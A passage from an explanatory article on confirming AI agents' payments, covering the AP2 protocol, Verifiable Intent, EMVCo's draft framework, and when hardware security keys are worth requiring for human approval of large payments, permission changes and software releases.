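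AP2 was still at an early stage in late 2026. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates version 0.2 to 28 April. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the company was handing over the protocol, along with Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard it developed with Mastercard. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how people give consent, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and shops check it afterwards.

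Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. The framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to information about what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In September, the head of the FIDO Alliance wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction was still an unresolved question.

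### Carrying a token again

A security key brings back part of the burden that banks removed when they moved to phone apps. Users have to remember to carry the key, and an agent's request may arrive when they have left it at home. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* reports that users may also need to connect or tap the key, enter its PIN and find the right credential on it. Version 5.8 makes the credential easier to find and requires the PIN less often.

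Losing the key is a more serious problem. The private keys never leave a YubiKey, so a thief can't copy them, but the owner can't back them up either. He has to register a second key in advance or have another way to prove who he is. If that is a link sent by email, the agent may be able to use it too. With neither, he is locked out, as HSBC customers with broken tokens were. Too many wrong PINs can also lock a security key, and resetting it erases the keys inside.

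A company needs a second person with a registered key and the authority to use it, so that a $500,000 payment doesn't have to wait two weeks while the usual approver is on holiday. But each extra key is another that someone can lose or leave in a laptop.

A phone avoids much of this because most people already carry one, it can hold a signing key in protected hardware, and its screen is large enough to show an amount and a payee. A separate key is safer if malware has infected the phone, but for most consumers the extra protection probably isn't worth a second device.

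The burden is easier to justify when approvals are rare. If fetching and using a key takes 30 seconds, one approval a week takes 26 minutes a year. At 24 approvals a day, it would take 12 minutes every day, and the user would probably leave the key plugged in and touch it without reading. Kaul's candidates for human approval include transfers above a set amount, payments to new recipients and the release of code to critical systems. Large payments to new recipients suit key confirmation best because they are hard to recover, criminals have good reason to forge them, and the approver can check the payee against a contract.

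Requiring a touch of the key also makes sense before someone widens an agent's permissions, for instance by letting it pay a supplier without asking or by switching off its confirmation prompts. One such approval affects many later actions, as does a change to a bank customer's list of trusted payees, so it deserves more effort than any one of those actions.

Publishing software is another good use for a key touch, because people who install a program can check the signature themselves. No developer will read every line before touching the key, but the touch still stops an attacker who has broken into the developer's computer from publishing under the developer's name at will. Most small purchases and emails don't need this protection. A shop can refund a shirt, and a touch doesn't correct an email that the agent has addressed to the wrong person.
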